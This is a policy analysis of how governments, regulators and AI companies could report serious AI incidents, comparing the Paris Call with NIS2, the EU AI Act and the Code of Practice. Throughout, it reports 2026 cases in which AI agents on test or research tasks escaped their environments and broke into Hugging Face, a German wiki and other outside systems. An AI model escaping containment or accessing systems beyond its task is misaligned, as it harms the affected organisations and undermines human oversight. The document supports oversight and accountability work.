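| Addressee | Which office receives the report? | Partly: three routes, no named office |
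| Trigger | Which events have to be reported? | Partly: broad categories, no definitions |
| Deadline | How soon, and counted from when? | No: information should be "timely" |
| Content | What goes into a report? | No, beyond a wish to align on classification |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see it? | Only for whistleblowers |
| Follow-up | What does the recipient do next? | No, beyond a general aim of "collective responses" |
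| Sanction | What happens if nobody reports? | No |

The Paris Call includes no sanction, which is unsurprising in a political declaration. Its failure to say who should receive reports is harder to excuse, because it would have been easy to fix. Each government could have named one office with a phone line staffed at all hours. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to an address for tips from the public, and a list of contacts in an annex would have made that mistake less likely.

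The declaration's other large gap is speed. Macron said participants in the Paris talks had backed faster sharing of serious incident alerts, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). But the declaration's only guidance on when such information should arrive is the word "timely", and a developer that took a month to finish its investigation could argue that a month was timely.

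### What other industries have learned

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams and pesticides, and sets out seven design dimensions. The Paris signatories have said something about two of them, the type of incident and how close to harm an event must come to be reported. The nature of the document settles a third by making their scheme voluntary. The signatories have not said what the reports are for, which bodies send and receive them, who may know the reporter's identity, or what the recipient does afterwards.

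The purpose of a reporting system matters most, because much of its design depends on it. A system can help an industry learn from its failures or hold companies to account for them. Wei and Heim found that systems which try to do both are rare, since the two aims usually require conflicting designs. A company will not volunteer an embarrassing event to an agency that may fine it, so the usual solution is separate systems. The Paris signatories put responsibility and information sharing in neighbouring commitments. They name the recipient only as "government", which could mean a regulator, a cybersecurity agency or a prime minister's office, and a developer would presumably tell each of them different things.

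Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA doesn't regulate airlines, it removes names from the reports, and the FAA has promised, with some exceptions, not to use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied it, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

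AI may turn out more like the railways than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages AI developers from sharing information, that developers have been reluctant to reveal technical details about their models, and that the industry has almost no labour unions of the kind that help run some of the FAA's other programmes. A country that wants candid reports could still copy the practice of sending them to a body that has no power to punish. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate, since it has technical staff and isn't a regulator.

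In research that Wei and Heim cite, US state laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The same research found that definitions mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Similarly, when the US road safety agency was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, they denied that defects were safety-related, in one case before recalling cars for the problem the agency had identified. Companies could respond in the same way to an undefined term like "AI control incidents".

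Someone who discovers an incident also has to know where to report it. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency, so the person reporting doesn't have to understand how the government is organised. A single contact like this would suit AI incidents, because an agent's break-in could concern a cybersecurity centre, a data protection authority and the ministry that owns the computers, and a foreign company is unlikely to know all three.

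The declaration gives the least attention to what happens after a report arrives, and its signatories did not create any institutions or infrastructure for serious AI incidents. According to Wei and Heim, the recipient can share the information with other parties, disclose it publicly, audit the company or take regulatory action. They warn that reporting is only the start of learning, which also requires somebody to investigate, analyse the causes and check that the repairs work. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks, held before the Paris meeting, in which policy experts discussed the institutions and infrastructure that countries need for such incidents.

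### From companies to governments

The signatories want rapid alerts to build on existing arrangements, "including cybersecurity arrangements", and this is sensible, because cybersecurity agencies already receive urgent reports at all hours. The EU's main law on the subject is the NIS2 directive of 2022. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. Under Article 23, an organisation that suffers a significant incident reports in stages to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority:

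- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. This indicates whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could feel the effects.
- Within 72 hours, it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. Where possible it includes indicators of compromise, technical traces by which others can recognise the same attacker.
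- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on the probable cause and the countermeasures. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

An incident counts as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The authorities should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where they can, and offer advice if asked. Reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but failing to report can lead to a fine. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 therefore has a rule for every row of the table above, even if national authorities apply some of them unevenly.

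The staged deadlines are the part most worth copying. They resolve the conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring little at first and letting the organisation correct itself later. Wei and Heim recommend considering the same approach for severe AI incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 24 hours of recording it internally, Services Australia would have heard by 13 August at the latest, four weeks before the email arrived.

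NIS2's one serious weakness as a model for AI is that it puts the reporting duty on the victim. A hospital must report that its systems have been disrupted, but the company whose agent disrupted them has no such duty unless its own services suffer, and many AI developers may not fall under the directive at all. Relying on the victim made sense when the intruders were criminals and spies, who would not report themselves. In the 2026 cases, the intruder belonged to a well-known company with a security team and detailed logs, and that company was often the only party able to explain what had happened.

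Developers can already use the existing channel. Article 30 of NIS2 allows any organisation, even one outside the directive's scope, to report significant incidents, cyber threats and near misses voluntarily, and reporting must not create new obligations for it. A signatory that wants to act on the Paris Call could therefore start now, at least in the EU, by reporting to the CSIRT of the victim's country. Governments could help by publishing a form with fields for the model involved and its intended task.

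A newer law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, covers software makers. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability in one of their products must report it, again with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. If an AI agent gets into a system through an unknown flaw, the maker of the flawed product might have to report it. But the law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a "malicious actor" has exploited it, and it is debatable whether a research agent that goes too far in pursuing its task is one.

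France, the host of the Paris meeting, has been slow to adopt these rules itself. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024, but the French government presented its bill only that month. The Senate passed it in March 2025, and the full National Assembly had still not voted on it at the end of that year. France's cybersecurity agency expects the law to cover about 15,000 organisations, compared with about 500 under the previous directive. Some reporting was already required during the delay, as French hospitals have had to report serious security incidents to the health authorities since 2017. But taking years to put the main arrangement in place weakens France's case for "strengthening existing reporting arrangements".

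### Between governments

Governments that want to warn each other have three things to build on, each designed for a different purpose.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the right people. Governments launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes so that their technical experts could test models together and compare methods. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were founding members, and Finland and the Netherlands take part indirectly through the EU. The United States was also a founding member, which makes the network useful for reaching a government that did not sign the Paris Call. However, the signatories mention the network only in connection with evaluation. Passing on urgent and confidential warnings would be a new job, and the institutes would need staff on call and permission to share what companies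 tell them.

The channel between the United States and China has the opposite problem. It has political backing but little visible substance. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a channel at their summit in Washington that week. The White House announcement refers to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government's refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither announcement repeated the reference to national security, so it is unclear whether the agreed channel is limited to such incidents.

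In New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had taken part in the Paris discussions the day before. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but evidently not because it opposed warning other governments about AI incidents.

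A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also reported Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. Preventing that mistake is the main reason to have such a line. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know within hours that nobody had ordered it, and a careful report a month later would be of little use. This purpose fits with the rest of the September summit, where the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries,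 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

But a crisis line would do little for routine learning. Governments rarely use such lines and choose their words carefully when they do, and a description of how agents got out of a test environment could help a rival's laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could delay even that. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Other countries may still copy the channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that it sets a precedent.

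Article 78(5) of the AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission and the member states to exchange companies' confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where necessary. They must first agree arrangements with those authorities that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The limit to "regulatory authorities" could exclude the British AI Security Institute, which would be a good recipient of voluntary reports because it is not a regulator. To make quick progress, the EU members among the Paris signatories could press for confidentiality arrangements with Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway. These take time, so it is better to negotiate them before an incident.

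EU countries have better arrangements for informing each other. Their national CSIRTs belong to a common network, and NIS2 requires a country to inform the other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when a significant incident concerns two or more member states. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom are outside this system, although national cybersecurity agencies warn each other informally.

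### Between AI companies

AI companies already have a forum for warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Its members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, therefore already belonged to the most important existing arrangement between companies. Mistral AI and Cohere signed the Call but did not belong to the Forum. Combining the two groups would give better coverage than either has alone, and the simplest way is probably to let more companies join the Forum's arrangement.

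It is less certain whether the agreement covers control incidents. When agents left their test environment and started editing a German website, they revealed a weakness in the environment, which may count as a vulnerability, and perhaps a capability of concern. But what the agents chose to do was the strange part of the case, and it fits none of the three categories well. Other developers most needed to hear about that behavior, since their own agents might have been doing the same.

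Competition law limits what companies can tell each other. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the American Sherman Act prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and companies can break these laws by exchanging information about future prices, output or product plans. Most incident warnings contain no such information. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. A 2015 law exempted private companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cyber threat indicators, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

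Warnings are harder to share when they reveal something about the developer's business. "Agents can reach the internet through this software" is safe to share. A warning such as "We are delaying our next model by two months because we can't contain it" is valuable to a competitor, and if several developers responded by agreeing to delay their models too, they might be restricting output in a way that competition law forbids. Lawyers would probably advise developers to leave such information out, even though the second warning may matter more for safety. It would help if competition authorities stated what AI companies may tell each other about incidents, and the Paris signatories could have promised such a statement.

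Secrecy is a further obstacle, but cybersecurity teams handle it with a simple system called the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks each message with a colour that shows how far the recipient may pass it on, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). The protocol isn't legally binding, but it works because teams that ignore it stop receiving messages. An AI company might reasonably wonder whether a competitor would follow it.

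### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an American developer that signed the Paris Call is training an agent to research hospital waiting times. On 1 March the agent finds a flaw in the booking system of a hospital in Finland, where NIS2 rules have applied since April 2025, and copies files containing patients' names. The hospital notices strange logins on 4 March and recognises the incident as significant. The developer finds the episode in its logs on 1 April.

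| Who learns of it | From whom | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's CSIRT | Hospital | By 5 March, in more detail by 7 March | NIS2 |
| Finland's data protection authority | Hospital | By 7 March | EU data protection law |
| Other EU states and ENISA | Finnish authorities | Promptly, if the incident concerns other member states | NIS2 |
| Hospital, that an AI agent did it | Developer | Some time after 1 April | Goodwill |
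| AI Office | Developer | After 1 April | AI Act, if it applies |
| US federal government | Developer or Finland | No date | Goodwill |
| Other Paris signatories | Finland or developer | No date | Paris Call |
| Other large developers | Developer | No date | Frontier Model Forum agreement |

Reporting on the victim's side works reasonably well. By 7 March, Finnish officials know that somebody has entered a hospital system and roughly what the intruder took. They don't know that the intruder was an AI agent, and they would probably suspect criminals, who often attack hospitals for ransom. For the next three and a half weeks, the Finnish authorities have evidence of the break-in and the developer has the explanation, but neither knows that the other has relevant information.

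The Paris Call would make the biggest difference to reporting between companies and government if information flowed in both directions. The signatories' wording allows this, but most discussion of incident reporting assumes that companies report to government. Finland's CSIRT could send the indicators of compromise to every large AI developer on 8 March and ask each to search its logs. The developer might then recognise its own agent within a day, instead of finding it by luck on 1 April. Something like this happened by accident in July, when OpenAI connected an alert from its own systems with a break-in that Hugging Face had already disclosed.

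If the developer does find the incident first, it has to decide which government to tell, and the Paris text gives no guidance. The Finnish government signed but the American government didn't, and none of the three routes includes the hospital. The developer should tell the hospital and Finland's CSIRT at the same time and within a day, because they can close the flaw and warn patients.

Finland has little reason to alert the Canadian or Japanese government until it knows that an AI agent was involved. After 1 April it has good reason to, because the same agent may have targeted hospitals in those countries. Finnish officials could share their own findings at once, but anything the developer had told the AI Office in confidence would have to wait for an arrangement under Article 78(5). If the hospital had been in Shanghai, the American government would have needed to call the Chinese government,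 assuming that the developer had informed the American government and that both governments considered an incident at one hospital serious enough.

Other developers would hear last, if they heard at all. The developer need only tell them that an agent with an ordinary research task broke into a hospital, and explain how to search their own logs for similar behaviour. This information includes no prices or release dates, so competition law should not prevent the developer from sharing it. The developer could send it to Google and Meta through the Forum on the day it found the incident. Mistral AI, which signed the same declaration as the developer, might learn of the incident only from the news.

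## Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Some companies that signed the Paris Call already had a legal duty to report serious incidents because they offer their models in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains two such duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive settings such as recruitment, credit scoring or running a power grid, or as safety components in products such as lifts. Article 55(1)(c) covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. If the Act covers the 2026 break-ins at all, they fall under Article 55, because the agents were taking tests or doing research tasks when they broke in.

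### High-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. It must report immediately, and the latest permissible date depends on the harm. Counting from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, it has:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states;
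- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for any other serious incident.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an organisation that uses a high-risk system and notices a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the organisation takes over the provider's duties. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

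Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, but bars it from altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes of the incident until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission cites modifying log files and overwriting training data as examples of such alterations. GovAI wants a similar rule for frontier developers.

Many high-risk systems are exempt from most of these reporting duties. Where another EU law already imposes an equivalent duty, as NIS2 does for energy and transport, providers report under Article 73 only when a system breaches fundamental rights. One of the Commission's examples is a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so cuts off poor areas first. Similar exceptions apply to banks and medical devices.

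The European Commission consulted on this guidance until 7 November 2025. No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so providers still have to work from a draft in which several examples are blank.

It is also unclear when the duty starts. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. On 29 June, EU governments gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, which simplifies and delays parts of the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a related duty, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, now applies only from 2 December 2027.

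Whether the same date applies to Article 73 depends on how the delay was drafted. In the Commission's original proposal, the delay covered the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the reporting duty has applied since August. But the delayed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk and there is nothing to report. That argument seems strong, so the Omnibus has probably postponed the duty in practice.

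### The definition of a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an event involving an AI system, or the "malfunctioning" of one, is a serious incident if it causes at least one of four kinds of harm, directly or indirectly. The European Commission explains each in its draft:

- "The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health." Serious harm includes a life-threatening injury, a condition that requires a stay in hospital, and a psychological illness that stops somebody from functioning day to day.
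- "A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure." Irreversible disruptions include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and damage to a rail junction that would take years to repair.
- "The infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." The word "serious" is missing here, but the Commission would read it in and count only significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity.
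- "Serious harm to property or the environment." Harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost is not decisive, but should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If a doctor relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the resulting harm. "Malfunctioning" is also broad, because the Commission includes any failure to perform as intended. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers while researching medical spending has clearly malfunctioned in this sense.

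The Act's list of four harms makes its definition narrow. A harm counts only if it has actually happened, so a near miss is never a serious incident, however alarming. The OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" lists almost the same four harms but also includes serious harm to communities, which the Act leaves out. That category best describes what OpenAI's agents did to the German wiki.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

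Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(c), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, and the only deadline is "without undue delay".

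The Code of Practice turns this phrase into numbers. Its deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
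| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines for death, infrastructure and other harms mirror Article 73, but its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent there. The Code assumes that a serious breach is a serious incident, though the Act's definition in Article 3(49) does not list it as one. Much of the argument about Hugging Face is over whether the Code may make that assumption.

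*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the rest of the procedure. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can send a root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns it has found by monitoring its model. It sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It has to keep the records for at least five years.

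The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The procedure has three stages, but the template seems to have no clear field to show whether a report is a first report, an update or the final one, an omission that act legal criticises.

The Code covers near misses, although the Act never mentions them. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three uses for them. Companies have to draw on near misses when they identify risks, and they have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model when near misses suggest that the risks have grown. Hennis does not count a fourth use, which is that the later stages of an incident report can include data on near misses, but only as background to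 something more serious. A company that has had no serious incident therefore does not have to tell the AI Office about its near misses, although it still has to consider them.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Mistral AI, Cohere and Domyn signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that have not signed still have the reporting duty in Article 55 and must show in some other way that they report without undue delay.

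The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only on 2 August 2026, although Article 55 has applied since August 2025. According to TNW, the same maximum fine applies to a company that refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for providers of high-risk systems that fail to report.

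### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI's staff made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. If the Code's five-day period began then, it ended on 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI publicly announced its role on 21 July and also informed the AI Office.

The AI Office is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The Anthropic investigation concerns the models that gained access to three outside organisations.

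The only steps known to the public so far are requests for information, the mildest of the Commission's formal powers, so "investigation" may suggest more than has happened. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first batch on 29 August. More than 30 providers, including Google, received one. Virkkunen later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether a company runs its models in environments they cannot break out of.

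By late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with more specific questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents four months after the breach, even though a reporting duty was in force.

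Views differ on what the Commission can do next. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can ultimately only impose fines. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, disagree. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask the Commission to use every available step, from evaluations to removal from the market. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. Scannell is right that a fine is the final sanction and that a model may stay available online regardless, but for a large company with European customers, a request backed by a fine of 3% of turnover is close to an order.

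A fine for the July report looks unlikely. The breach, its discovery and the Code's deadline all came before 2 August, so OpenAI could object that the Commission is applying its new powers to earlier conduct. A fine for an incomplete answer to a request sent after that date would not raise this problem, which may be one reason the Commission started by requesting information.

OpenAI's handling of two other events shows how much discretion a company has. It filed an incident report about the German wiki, where serious harm is hard to find. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that such reports were "not just a tick-box". TNW points out that the filing date is crucial under a rule of "without undue delay" but has not been disclosed, and that nobody has said which obligation OpenAI thought it was fulfilling. OpenAI had five days to report if the wiki incident counted as a cybersecurity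 breach, fifteen if it counted as serious harm to property, and no deadline if it was misbehaviour without a listed harm.

OpenAI filed no official report on the "RubyGems" incident, which shares its name with a code repository for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said the AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be to require a report.

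Hennis plausibly attributes the wiki report to OpenAI's public position. The company had just said that the industry needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The Code also makes reporting safer by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission does not promise to refrain from using the information. But it removes one argument for staying silent, which may be partly why OpenAI reported the wiki.

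### Is a break-in a serious incident?

The Hugging Face breach is hard to fit within the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is doubtful that it counts as critical infrastructure, and any disruption was reversible because the company recovered. The limited loss of data did not make anybody's property useless.

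The remaining ground is fundamental rights. The agents obtained private data and credentials, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so unlawful access to a large amount of personal information might qualify. However, the Commission's draft for high-risk systems would count only significant interference on a large scale. To rely on fundamental rights here, the AI Office would have to interpret the definition more broadly than the Commission proposed for those systems.

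Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. They add that the Commission has since clarified, in non-binding guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. They link to an article by Bastians and Herbosch in support, which at first seems contradictory because its summary states that the Hugging Face incident "was reportable" under the Act and that future ones may not be.

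The two views can be reconciled, because an incident outside the four harms listed in the Act can still be reportable if the guidelines or the Code cover it. That may be enough to require a report from a company like OpenAI, which signed the Code. A developer that never signed could insist that only the four harms count and challenge the Commission to prove otherwise in court. The duty to report would also be harder to establish if the next breach happened inside a developer's own systems or involved only models that nobody outside the company can use.

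The European Commission's best legal argument is that Article 3(49) refers to "AI systems", while Article 55 deals with models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. In its draft guidance, the Commission notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems, and refers providers of general-purpose models to the Code and the guidelines. On this view, the Commission has filled a gap in the Act's definition.

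This argument only partly supports the Commission's position. The mismatch between "system" and "model" means a court would have to adapt the definition, most obviously by replacing one word with the other and keeping the four harms. Adding a fifth kind of harm is a bigger step, and a court might well hold that only the legislature can take it. The Commission would have a decent case based on the law's purpose, since the Act expressly requires the same providers to protect their models against cyberattacks. But companies with five days to report should not have to guess how a judge would weigh the law's purpose against its wording.

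### One cause or many

Another weakness of the draft guidance on Article 73 is its assumption that one system causes the harm. This will matter more as companies deploy many agents at once. Under the Commission's test, an incident is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Every example in the draft centres on a single system, such as a credit scoring tool that wrongly flags a borrower.

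Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and the break-in would almost certainly still have happened without any one of them. If each agent counts as a separate system, then under this test none of them caused the harm, which is absurd. In this case the AI Office can easily avoid that result by treating the agents as a single system, since they ran for one developer, many of them on the same model.

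The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose one provider's software decides which hospital patients are urgent, and another's allocates the beds. Each works as documented, but together they leave a patient waiting too long. Each provider could truthfully report that its own system had not malfunctioned. Only the hospital could see the whole sequence, and the draft requires it to inform the providers but gives no guidance on which one should report.

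The Code handles this somewhat better, because reports under it should cover the chain of events and the factors that contributed to the model's behaviour, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period. The final guidance on Article 73 could adopt this approach and add that each provider should report what it knows when several systems may have contributed.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

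Even if a break-in counts as a serious incident, the Act may not cover it, because the agents were in training or under test and the Act mostly applies to models on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market.

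According to Huxiu's analysis, a provider is whoever places a model on the market under their own name, and placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU. A research model isn't a general-purpose model until then, so the duties in Article 55, including incident reporting, start only at release. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face breach mainly on an internal research model it never released. Constantin (2026) pointed out in August, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that Europe's rules may not cover that model.

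According to OpenAI's first announcement, only one of the models in the attack was unreleased. If another was already on the European market, OpenAI was its provider and had the Article 55 duty for it, whatever the status of the unreleased model. That would help the Commission in this case, but it could not rely on the same circumstances in future incidents, because a developer's most capable model is usually one it has not yet released.

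Critics of the narrow reading first dispute what counts as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public. Recital 97 partly supports this. It exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might fail this test. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied: "That is not enough for legal certainty."

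Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", not only from its release or use. It would be strange to require a company to manage those risks and then ignore an incident that happens during development. But the duty falls on providers of models with systemic risk, so it may start only once a model is on the market, and then apply retrospectively to how the company built it.

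The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory that aims to gather reliable data about a system. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have that aim, since they intended to keep their models inside a simulation or a closed environment and failed. On a literal reading, the exemption can therefore still apply when an agent attacks a real company, and a company that plans a careful trial in the real world has more duties than one whose model gets there by accident.

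A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that once a model escapes and affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

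Scannell thinks this stretches the law. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that lawmakers never envisaged agents that escape during tests. It would be odd to say that a company had put an agent into service if it escaped against the company's wishes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, objects that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

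Uuk has the better argument about what the law should achieve, and Scannell about what its words mean. The exemption exists to let researchers build and test models without paperwork while the risks stay inside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers. But the Act's duties depend on a model's release, not on whether it has had an effect in Europe. The Commission's test would also, oddly, cover a model that broke into a Finnish hospital but not the same model if it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, although both events would reveal the same failure. To prevent the next incident, the AI Office would want to know about both.

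Lagodinsky suggests changing the law if an overly broad reading of the exemption prevails. An amendment could require providers of models with systemic risk to report any case in which a model under development gains unauthorised access to outside systems, wherever those systems are. This would settle both the question about harm and the one about testing, but it would take time, as the Omnibus has just passed through the legislature.

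### How the Paris Call compares

The signatories' promises on incident reporting are broader than the AI Act's requirements, but none of them is enforceable. The table compares them with the Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models, which is the closer equivalent.

| | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Signatories, by their own choice |
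| Trigger | Serious incidents; the Commission includes cybersecurity breaches | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and other material precursor signals |
| Near misses | Companies track them but report them only as background | Within the wording, on a broad reading |
| Models in testing | Disputed | No exemption |
| Deadline | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | "Timely" |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Governments and AI companies, with no named office |
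| Sharing outside the EU | Possible under confidentiality arrangements | An aim |
| Sharing between companies | No duty | An aim |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

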